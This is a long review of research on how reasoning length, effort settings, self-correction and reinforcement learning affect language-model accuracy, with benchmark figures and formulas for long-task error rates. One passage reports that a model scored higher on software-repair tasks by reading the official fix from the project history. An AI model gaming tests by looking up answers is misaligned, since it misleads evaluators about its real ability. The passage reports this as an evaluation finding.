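Some studies compare the average length of right and wrong answers over a whole test. This can be very misleading, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, and uses 10,000 on each hard one and gets 40% right. Its long answers are wrong 12 times as often as its short ones, but stopping at 2,000 tokens on the hard questions might have lowered its accuracy on them to 10%.

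Comparing several answers to the same question holds its difficulty constant. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question and left out any that hit the length limit. On three sets of contest mathematics, an updated R1 scored 78.2% with a random answer, 83.3% with the shortest and 58.9% with the longest. Harder questions did need more reasoning, and the models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest third, but shorter attempts at the same question were more often right.

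A link between longer answers and more errors doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors. A model that starts with a mistake has to backtrack, which lengthens its answer. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled answers from their model s1 until they fit a length limit, a tight limit gave higher accuracy than a loose one. They suspected that the short answers had been on the right track from the start. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports this explanation. In its tests, the share of steps spent on abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors more consistently than length did.

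In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) paired short and long answers that followed the same plan, where the longer answer had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. In one Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 before the pairing and almost none after it. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer answers to MATH problems were only half a point less accurate. For five models distilled from R1, they were 1.9 points more accurate. Where the extra tokens helped, they tended to contain checks, while restating or elaborating made no difference. The pairing can't measure any benefit from longer reasoning that leads a model to a better plan, because it excludes those cases.

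The most direct way to test how longer reasoning affects accuracy is to give a model the same questions with different computation budgets. The amount of computation then doesn't depend on the question or on whether the model started badly.

### Inverse scaling

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as computation rises, and designed most of their tasks to provoke it. They asked nine models to reason within different budgets. In a separate test, they sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length.

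In a counting task with distractions, the prompt states that someone has, for example, an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks for the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning. With larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with mathematical distractions and 80% with code. It often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distraction. With five mathematical distractions, R1's accuracy dropped from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but this drop didn't appear when the researchers assigned the reasoning budgets.

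OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored such distractions, but familiar wording misled it. One question resembled the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but asked only how many rooms there were, and the answer was one. On questions like this, o3 did better when irrelevant sentences made the puzzle harder to recognize.

In one task, models estimated students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its estimates got worse. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely prevented this. Some other models also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several showed no clear trend.

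In logic grid puzzles, the models matched people to attributes using a list of clues. Longer answers were less accurate for all the models, and often tested one hypothesis after another. With assigned reasoning budgets, however, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, while most of o3's changes were within the margin of error. Much of the apparent harm from longer reasoning may therefore arise because failing attempts tend to run longer.

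The counting results for Claude are the strongest evidence of harm, because accuracy fell in both kinds of test. However, the budget prompts included phrases such as "think harder", which may have suggested that the questions were harder than they were. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. The experiments show that extra reasoning can make a model less accurate, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

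### The price of higher effort in 2026

Sun and colleagues ran eight models from 2026 on the same tasks at several effort levels. The models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but not always. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks at "xhigh" effort that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved at "high". Each task was run only once per setting, and in repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The eight failures therefore don't show that higher effort made those tasks harder for the model.

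On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on software repairs, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The model wrote more per call and made more calls, each of which had to process the growing record of its work. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

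Some of the apparent gain on the software repairs came from looking up the answers. The project files included the project's history, which could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". With the history removed and internet access restricted, its score at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Longer reasoning also makes users wait. If their time is valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, waiting made up more than 80% of the estimated cost of running GPT-5.6-terra on the command-line tasks. With a deadline, a good answer can arrive too late to use. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 decisions with reasoning on and in 74 with it off. But the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low reasoning effort to 91.1% at high effort. *Realtime-Bench* (2026)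 gives the example of Tetris, where a model has time to compare placements while a piece is high above the stack but must decide faster as the piece falls.

### Letting the model decide how long to reason

Ideally, a model would reason briefly on easy questions and longer on hard ones. Hassid and colleagues' token counts show that reasoning models already do this to some extent. The models do it much less well when they have to plan ahead.

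Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of five, 10 or 20 questions, with points for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. A good strategy would put valuable, solvable questions first. The models mostly worked in the order the questions appeared and spent fewer tokens on later ones, and the points had almost no effect. Five of the models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. When advised to plan, they spread their tokens more evenly but still didn't favor the valuable questions.

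Sun and colleagues had models choose their own effort level after reading a task description, but this had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. A better method was to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the answer failed a check. This matched or beat the highest effort alone for every model, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond. However, the method needs a reliable check, which on an exam means the answer key, and it gives the model a second attempt, which the fixed setting doesn't allow.

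Better models may also be better at matching the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on spatial puzzles at medium effort and found that those using more reasoning tokens tended to score lower. The stronger models reasoned at length mainly on hard puzzles, while the weaker ones reasoned for almost as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

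### Which tasks gain from longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helps most when a question can be solved in steps and the model already gets it right some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solved them. Length hardly affected accuracy on the easiest questions, which the model answered correctly anyway, or on the hardest, which it got wrong at any length. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when answers were about as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter, and fell when they were shorter or longer than that.

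Other tasks depend less on working through steps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear link between reasoning length and accuracy on tests of visual perception, where a model may have misread the image before it starts to reason. In OpenAI's comparison of replies to open-ended prompts, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

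Reasoning has had mixed results on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's accuracy on short factual questions from 20.1% to 41.4%, but that reasoning for longer did not reliably raise it further. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its rate of false answers also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%, probably because it guessed more often instead of declining to answer.

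## Whether reasoning models correct their own mistakes

Longer reasoning should help partly because it gives a model more opportunity to catch its own mistakes. DeepSeek's word counts could not show that R1-Zero was doing this, since a model can write "wait" without correcting anything. A more direct test is to insert a known mistake into the model's text and see whether the model still reaches the right answer.

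### The same mistake in the user's text and in the model's

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether models leave mistakes uncorrected because they lack the knowledge to fix them or because they don't use it. The benchmark has three sets of questions with wrong answers. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. The second has 1,313 questions from GSM8K, and GPT-4.1 altered one step of each solution so that it led to a wrong answer. The third has 448 solutions in which a language model made a real mistake, taken from the PRM800K data of Lightman and colleagues.

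Each mistake appears once in the user's message, along with the question, and once at the start of the model's own reply, where the model continues as if it had just written the mistake itself. Only the markers that show who is speaking change. In one example, the text states that 1 + 1 is 3. The model replied that the answer is 2 when the mistake was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

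Tsui compares the two conditions with a measure called the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}$$

A blind spot of 0 means that the model does equally well whether the mistake is the user's or its own, and 1 means that it never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 65.2% of the altered GSM8K problems when the mistake was the user's and 1.9% when it was its own, so its blind spot on these problems is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%.

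The average blind spot of 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. This table gives their average accuracy. The last column is for replies in which Tsui added "Wait" after the model's mistake.

| Questions | Mistake in user's message | Mistake in model's reply | Model's reply, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Altered GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real mistakes from PRM800K | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

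Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the mistakes in its own reply, while Mistral Small recovered from 4.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, recovered from 99.7% of the trivial mistakes in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

The blind spot may depend partly on where the mistake appears in the conversation, not only on who made it. When the mistake is in a user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning, but when its own reply already contains an answer, it may have nothing left to write. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design can't separate these two effects.

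Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier used "Wait" to prolong s1's reasoning, but the model answered only two more AIME questions correctly. The gains differ because every reply in Tsui's test starts with a mistake, so reconsidering it can only help, whereas in ordinary use many of the answers a model reconsiders are already right.

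### Reasoning models, and mistakes that occur naturally

Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. A negative blind spot means that a model recovered more often from its own mistakes than from the user's. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 correctly answered 91.6% of the altered GSM8K problems when the mistake was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's. The 8-billion-parameter version was an exception on the trivial questions, where it scored 46.2% with its own mistakes and 90.6% with the user's.

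Qwen3 gives the cleanest comparison because the same parameters can run with long reasoning on or off. Across the three sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in its own reply with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, it recovered from 79.3%. The model could therefore fix most of these mistakes in either mode, but with reasoning off it rarely went back to them unless "Wait" was added.

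The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. Tsui collected wrong answers that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had written and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions. These figures come from samples of 76 to 274 mistakes, so they are imprecise.

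Tsui reads these successes as a lower bound on the share of natural mistakes that a model knew enough to catch. Some could also be lucky second attempts, which would make the true share smaller. Either way, the 64.5% figure mostly covers mistakes that a model could easily recognize, and a model leaves fewer of those in its own work. Putting "Wait" after every answer would remove far less than 89% of small models' errors.

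### Mistakes planted partway through a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted mistakes in seven models' solutions before the models had reached an answer. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered this opening, for example by moving a decimal point, switching multiplication to division or changing "60% of" to "60% more than". The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. In a second version, the opening came from a different model.

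The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | GSM8K, no mistake | GSM8K, mistake in own opening | GSM8K, mistake in another model's opening | MATH, no mistake | MATH, mistake in own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
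| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% |

R1's score fell seven points on GSM8K and two on MATH. The three smallest models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, fell from about 90% to about 10% on GSM8K. QwQ, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, recovered well from mistakes in an opening it had written itself, but badly when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ learned in training to check for mistakes in text written in its own style, so an unfamiliar style didn't prompt it to check.

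The larger non-reasoning models recovered from many mistakes too. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 instead, and Llama 3.3 continued with an overtime rate of $15. The model then wrote that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, and corrected the rate to $12.

R1's lead can't all come from its training as a reasoning model, because R1 is also about nine times as large as the next largest model in the test. Silver and colleagues note that the planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones, since the model would not have written them itself. Many of the planted mistakes directly contradict the question, as in Eliza's case, so rereading the question is enough to find them.

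### Recovering from a whole line of bad reasoning

A reasoning model's mistake can extend well beyond one step. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed four kinds of text at the start of a model's chain of thought and left the chain unfinished so the model could change course.

- Uninformative text has phrases such as "Let me check that" but nothing about the problem.
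- Irrelevant text solves a completely different question.
- Misdirecting text solves a slightly different one. In one example, the question asks for the value of a polynomial at 8, and the text works out the value of a similar polynomial at 6.
- Incorrect text works on the right question and reaches a wrong answer.

One study tested five models distilled from R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. In a separate task, the models judged whether each of the texts used in those tests was helpful. The larger models identified irrelevant text almost perfectly. All the models were poor at identifying incorrect reasoning, and were better at solving the questions than at judging someone else's solution.

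A model that could identify bad reasoning could not necessarily recover from it. Every kind of text tested lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of the model's original accuracy. The larger models were more vulnerable to short irrelevant text. When the text was the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of thought, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. Two other families of reasoning models, including s1's successor, showed a similar pattern.

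Yang and colleagues read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses to these short irrelevant texts, 30 successes and 30 failures. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its chain of thought that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its final response, and in five it reached the right answer by chance. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the irrelevant material. The model appeared to reconsider at least once in 29 of the failures, but it only checked steps within the wrong problem and never whether it was solving the right one.

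Adding an instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the planted text with "But wait, let me think again" helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect text and full-length misdirecting text. Even then, the models were at most about half as accurate with those two kinds of text as they were without any planted text.

The same 70-billion-parameter model had recovered from most of the altered GSM8K solutions in Tsui's test. The questions in this test were often harder than Tsui's, and the incorrect text was a full chain of thought that ended in a stated answer. So a model may reliably fix a wrong number in a short solution but still fail to abandon a long, incorrect argument.

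### Revising finished answers

Huang and colleagues found that 2023 models usually became less accurate when they revised their reasoning without outside information. Reasoning models might do better, since they already check their work before answering.

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, such as whether an essay makes a required point. GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met each item, and a problem counted as solved only if the answer met them all. Models could revise their answers up to four times and could stop sooner. They were tested both without feedback and with a list of the items their last answer had failed.

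| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| o1 | 18.5% | 18.3% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points overall on its own. Reasoning models did slightly better than comparable non-reasoning ones. For example, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 points, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. Results also varied by field. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law but little in mathematics.

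Lee and colleagues tested whether models fail to identify what needs fixing or fail to fix it. They gave two models the full checklist without telling them which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. When models were given only half of the items they had failed, they fixed those and mostly left the rest unfixed. Lee and colleagues conclude that finding the faults is the main obstacle.

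But the checklists probably make revision look easier than it is. For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, and people then reviewed it. An item can therefore reveal part of the answer as well as where to look. This is a milder form of the problem that Huang and colleagues found with answer keys.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compared 11 correction methods on questions in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 1 to 22 points on all six question sets used to test it. The paper also reports that reasoning models gained little, and suggests that they have already made most of the corrections they can.

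The evidence on reasoning models is weak. The one that gained little from correction is DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model in the usual sense. Tie and colleagues count it as one because its developers used R1's output in its training. They include R1 itself only in a comparison of first answers. DeepSeek-V3 also had some large gains. Self-Refine raised its GPQA score from 31.4% to 51.1%, but changed its MATH score by less than a point. Reflexion without external tools lowered its score on all six test sets.

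Self-Refine raised the GSM8K score of QwQ-32B, a true reasoning model, from 63.4% to 83.8%. But Silver and colleagues measured 95.2% for an earlier version of QwQ that answered only once. The low first score suggests a fault in the prompt or the software that read the answers, so revision may have fixed problems that a better set-up would have avoided. Each score is also based on only about 100 questions.

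Tie and colleagues also measured how many answers Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired and spoiled. One method, chain-of-verification, has the model write questions to check the facts in its answer, answer them separately and then revise. On HotpotQA, this method repaired 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. By the break-even rule, it should help a model that starts below about 89% accuracy. Claude started just below that, at 88.3%, and gained 0.2 points.

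In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) prompted two small models distilled from R1 to check their answers to mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's stayed at 74.6%. The larger model's score on the 2024 AIME fell by 1.8 points. The newer reasoning models in the SELF-POT tests also gained almost nothing from revising their mathematics answers.

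### Why a model can correct itself and still revise badly

These results are compatible with the planted-error tests, even though R1 recovered from nearly every planted error. One reason is that a model has already checked its answer by the time it finishes, so the mistakes that remain are mainly ones its checks miss.

A reasoning model may gain little from reviewing its finished answers, because it has already corrected most of the mistakes it can recognize. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in its first attempts at 100 questions. Thirty are slips it can recognize, and the other 10 come from false beliefs that it can't recognize. If it corrects 90% of the slips as it reasons, it fixes 27 of the 40 errors, or 68%. Only three of the 13 errors left in its finished answers are slips. A later review that corrects slips at the same rate fixes about 2.7 of the 13, or 21%. Since 87 answers are already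 right, the review lowers the model's score if it makes more than about 3% of them wrong.

The model may also review its answer less thoroughly. On RefineBench, R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first answer and contained far fewer phrases associated with checking and correcting. One problem was to find the average number of balls a person must throw into three boxes before no two boxes hold the same number. In its first answer, R1 tried several approaches and questioned its steps. By the third turn, it mostly confirmed that its answer was consistent and wrote that "no substantive refinements are needed".

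Training could explain this. R1's reinforcement learning for reasoning graded single responses, so it gave the model little training in reviewing an answer it had already submitted. SCoRe, by contrast, rewarded the second attempt directly.

R1's revisions on RefineBench also introduced more errors than they corrected. In the first revision, 1.4% of judgements changed from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. In the second, 8.1% changed from wrong to right and 19.1% from right to wrong. These percentages must refer to individual checklist items, since R1 fully solved fewer than 9% of the problems. The share of fully solved problems barely changed between the two revisions, so most of the new errors must have been in answers that were already incomplete.

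Seeing its earlier wrong answer may make a model less likely to correct it. Li and colleagues collected questions that their models solved between a third and two-thirds of the time, showed the models their wrong solutions, told them that they had failed, and asked for an analysis and a correction. At the start of training on this task, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded only 15.2% of the time, less than half the rate expected from a fresh attempt at the same questions. The required format may also have lowered the success rate by cutting short the model's usual reasoning.

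Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to correct its own mistakes, rewarding its analysis when the corrected answer was right. Its success rate at fixing its known failures rose to a peak of 31.9%, and its average score on ordinary mathematics tests rose from 74.6% to 77.8%. Standard GRPO on the same data reached 76.4%, so training on corrections accounts for about 1.4 points of the 3.2-point gain.

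### How often reflection changes an answer

If reasoning models correct themselves mainly before they answer, their chains of thought should contain the corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked for them in the chains of eight models. It located the first candidate answer in each chain, treated everything after it as reflection, and checked whether each reflection changed the answer.

Most reflections kept the answer the model already had, whether it was right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Models also reflected more on easier problems. On MATH, they reached a first candidate answer early and much of the remaining text was reflection, whereas on harder problems they reached one later and reflected less afterward. This fits the earlier result that halving R1's reasoning on GSM8K hardly affected its accuracy.

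The 2% is a share of reflections, so the share of questions affected could be higher. If a chain contains five reflections on average, corrections in 2% of them could affect up to 10% of the questions. The count also excludes corrections made before the model first states an answer, such as fixing a wrong sum halfway through a solution. Silver and colleagues planted the mistakes in their experiment at that earlier stage. The two results are compatible if models make most of their useful corrections while working towards an answer.

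Reflections that only confirm an answer are hard to count automatically. Many contain phrases such as "that's correct", but others just repeat an earlier conclusion. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore used a language model to find the reflective steps in a chain of reasoning and judge whether each one affirmed what came before. Models were somewhat less certain of the first words of a confirming step than of the first words of other reflections. Software might be able to use that difference to detect confirming steps as they start and leave them out.

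Checking improves only wrong answers, but right answers get checked too because they can't be identified beforehand. Checking is worthwhile if the rare corrections justify the computation used for all the checks. Models reflect most on easy problems, where errors are rarest, so much of that computation seems avoidable.

### Whether training created the behavior

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's "aha moment" as a product of reinforcement learning. Other researchers argue that the base model could already produce such moments and that training only made them more common.

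Liu, Chen and colleagues tested base models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote passages in which it reconsidered its reasoning. They also argued that GRPO itself causes part of the growth in response length. The usual version divides the penalty for a wrong response by the response's length, so each token of a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty. This encourages long wrong responses even when the extra text is useless.

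The planted-error tests support the view that models can correct their mistakes before they receive reasoning training. Silver and colleagues saw explicit corrections in models without that training, and they conclude that reasoning training amplifies existing traits. Tsui's results show that the single word "Wait" can bring out most of the corrections that a reasoning model makes.

Tsui traced models' failure to correct their own mistakes to the data that developers use for fine-tuning. In five common datasets of instructions and replies, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two datasets of output from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though fewer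 than 2% of the examples were about mathematics and most of the tests were. On the altered GSM8K solutions, its recovery from its own mistakes rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Part of the reduction in the blind spot there came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's mistakes, where its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

Tsui also triggered corrections without changing the text or the parameters. The method compares a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, when a mistake is the user's and when the same mistake is the model's own. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards those for the user's mistake raised its recovery rate on the altered GSM8K solutions from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The word "Wait" hardly moves the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

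Base models differ in how much of this behavior they start with, and the difference affects how much reinforcement learning improves them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

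Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results, went back after failed attempts, set intermediate goals and sometimes worked backwards from the target. Llama rarely did any of this. When Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples that showed these behaviors, the same reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right ones, as long as they showed the behaviors. Examples of meaningless text of the same length did not help. So reinforcement learning strengthened behaviors that the model already used occasionally, and did much less for a model that lacked them. However, both models were small, and the test was Countdown, a narrow game that rewards trial and error.

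### The pass@k argument and its replies

The broader dispute is over whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems.

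Suppose that a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on a test, and that training raises this to 90% for four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. Pass@1, the expected share of problems solved in one attempt, rises from 10% to 72%. With 50 attempts per problem, the base model solves $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%, of the problems, and the trained model only 80%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that such training makes a model find good solutions more often without teaching it new kinds of reasoning. They found that distillation from a stronger model could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

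One objection is that base models can guess the right answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Language models don't guess at random, but the example shows that one right answer in a thousand attempts is weak evidence of reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them. They also saw a similar pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

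Wen, Liu and colleagues developed this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also in 2025. They counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and used a language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems, even with very large numbers of attempts. The result depends on the judge, which can miss errors in long solutions or reject valid solutions. The advantage was less clear on easier tests, where the base model often reasoned correctly.

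*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by a group at the chip company Nvidia, replied instead that most experiments had stopped training too early. The group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and on some mathematics tests the trained model had little or no advantage when both models were allowed many attempts. The experiment shows that longer training can add abilities. It does not show that longer training can create self-correction in a model that has none, because the starting model had already learned to reason by distillation from R1.

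These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Short training on mathematics, which base models have already seen a lot of, mostly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find. Longer training on unfamiliar tasks can produce solutions that were too rare to find before. The pass@k experiments don't count corrections, so they provide only indirect evidence about the "aha moment". The direct evidence, from base models and from Gandhi and colleagues' comparison, suggests that self-correction exists before reinforcement learning. Training then makes it common and probably more accurate.

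## How small error rates limit long tasks

Self-correction matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets 99% of its steps right looks nearly perfect on short questions, but it has several hundred chances to fail in a task of several hundred steps.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

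$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 50% success, a model with $p = 0.99$ has a horizon of $-0.6931 / -0.01005$, or about 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, the horizon is about 693 steps, so raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point makes it ten times as long. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. At $p = 0.99$, it is 22 steps for 80% success and only one step for 99% success.

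People often cite this arithmetic as a reason for pessimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can finish, and raising it to 99.75% doubles that length again. Scores on short tests can therefore barely change while the length keeps doubling.

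The formula leaves out recovery. If a model with $p = 0.99$ catches and undoes 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps end up wrong, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to about 346. This assumes that every mistake is equally easy to catch, that undoing it leaves no damage, and that checking never spoils a correct step. If the checks spoiled 0.2% of the correct steps, the horizon would be about 174 steps. If they spoiled 1%, it would be about 58, and the model would do better without checking, as the break-even rule implies.

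### A long task with the plan supplied

A model can fail a long task because it plans badly, lacks some knowledge, or makes a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips should cause failure. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and states the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

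Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to do this task without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each addition against the total the model had stated on the turn before, so they did not count an earlier mistake again. Looking up a number or adding two numbers caused little trouble alone. The hard part was keeping track of the total while also looking up numbers. When the researchers supplied the numbers directly, accuracy declined more slowly.

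Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones already had nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn. Majority voting on each turn gave Gemma 3 12B only a marginal gain, even with as many tokens as a chain of thought would use.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

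Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the record contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Greater size largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record was correct, but got worse as the researchers added mistakes.

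The likely cause is the same training that lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, since a list of wrong totals probably continues with another wrong total. The snowballing errors that Zhang and colleagues reported also fit this explanation.

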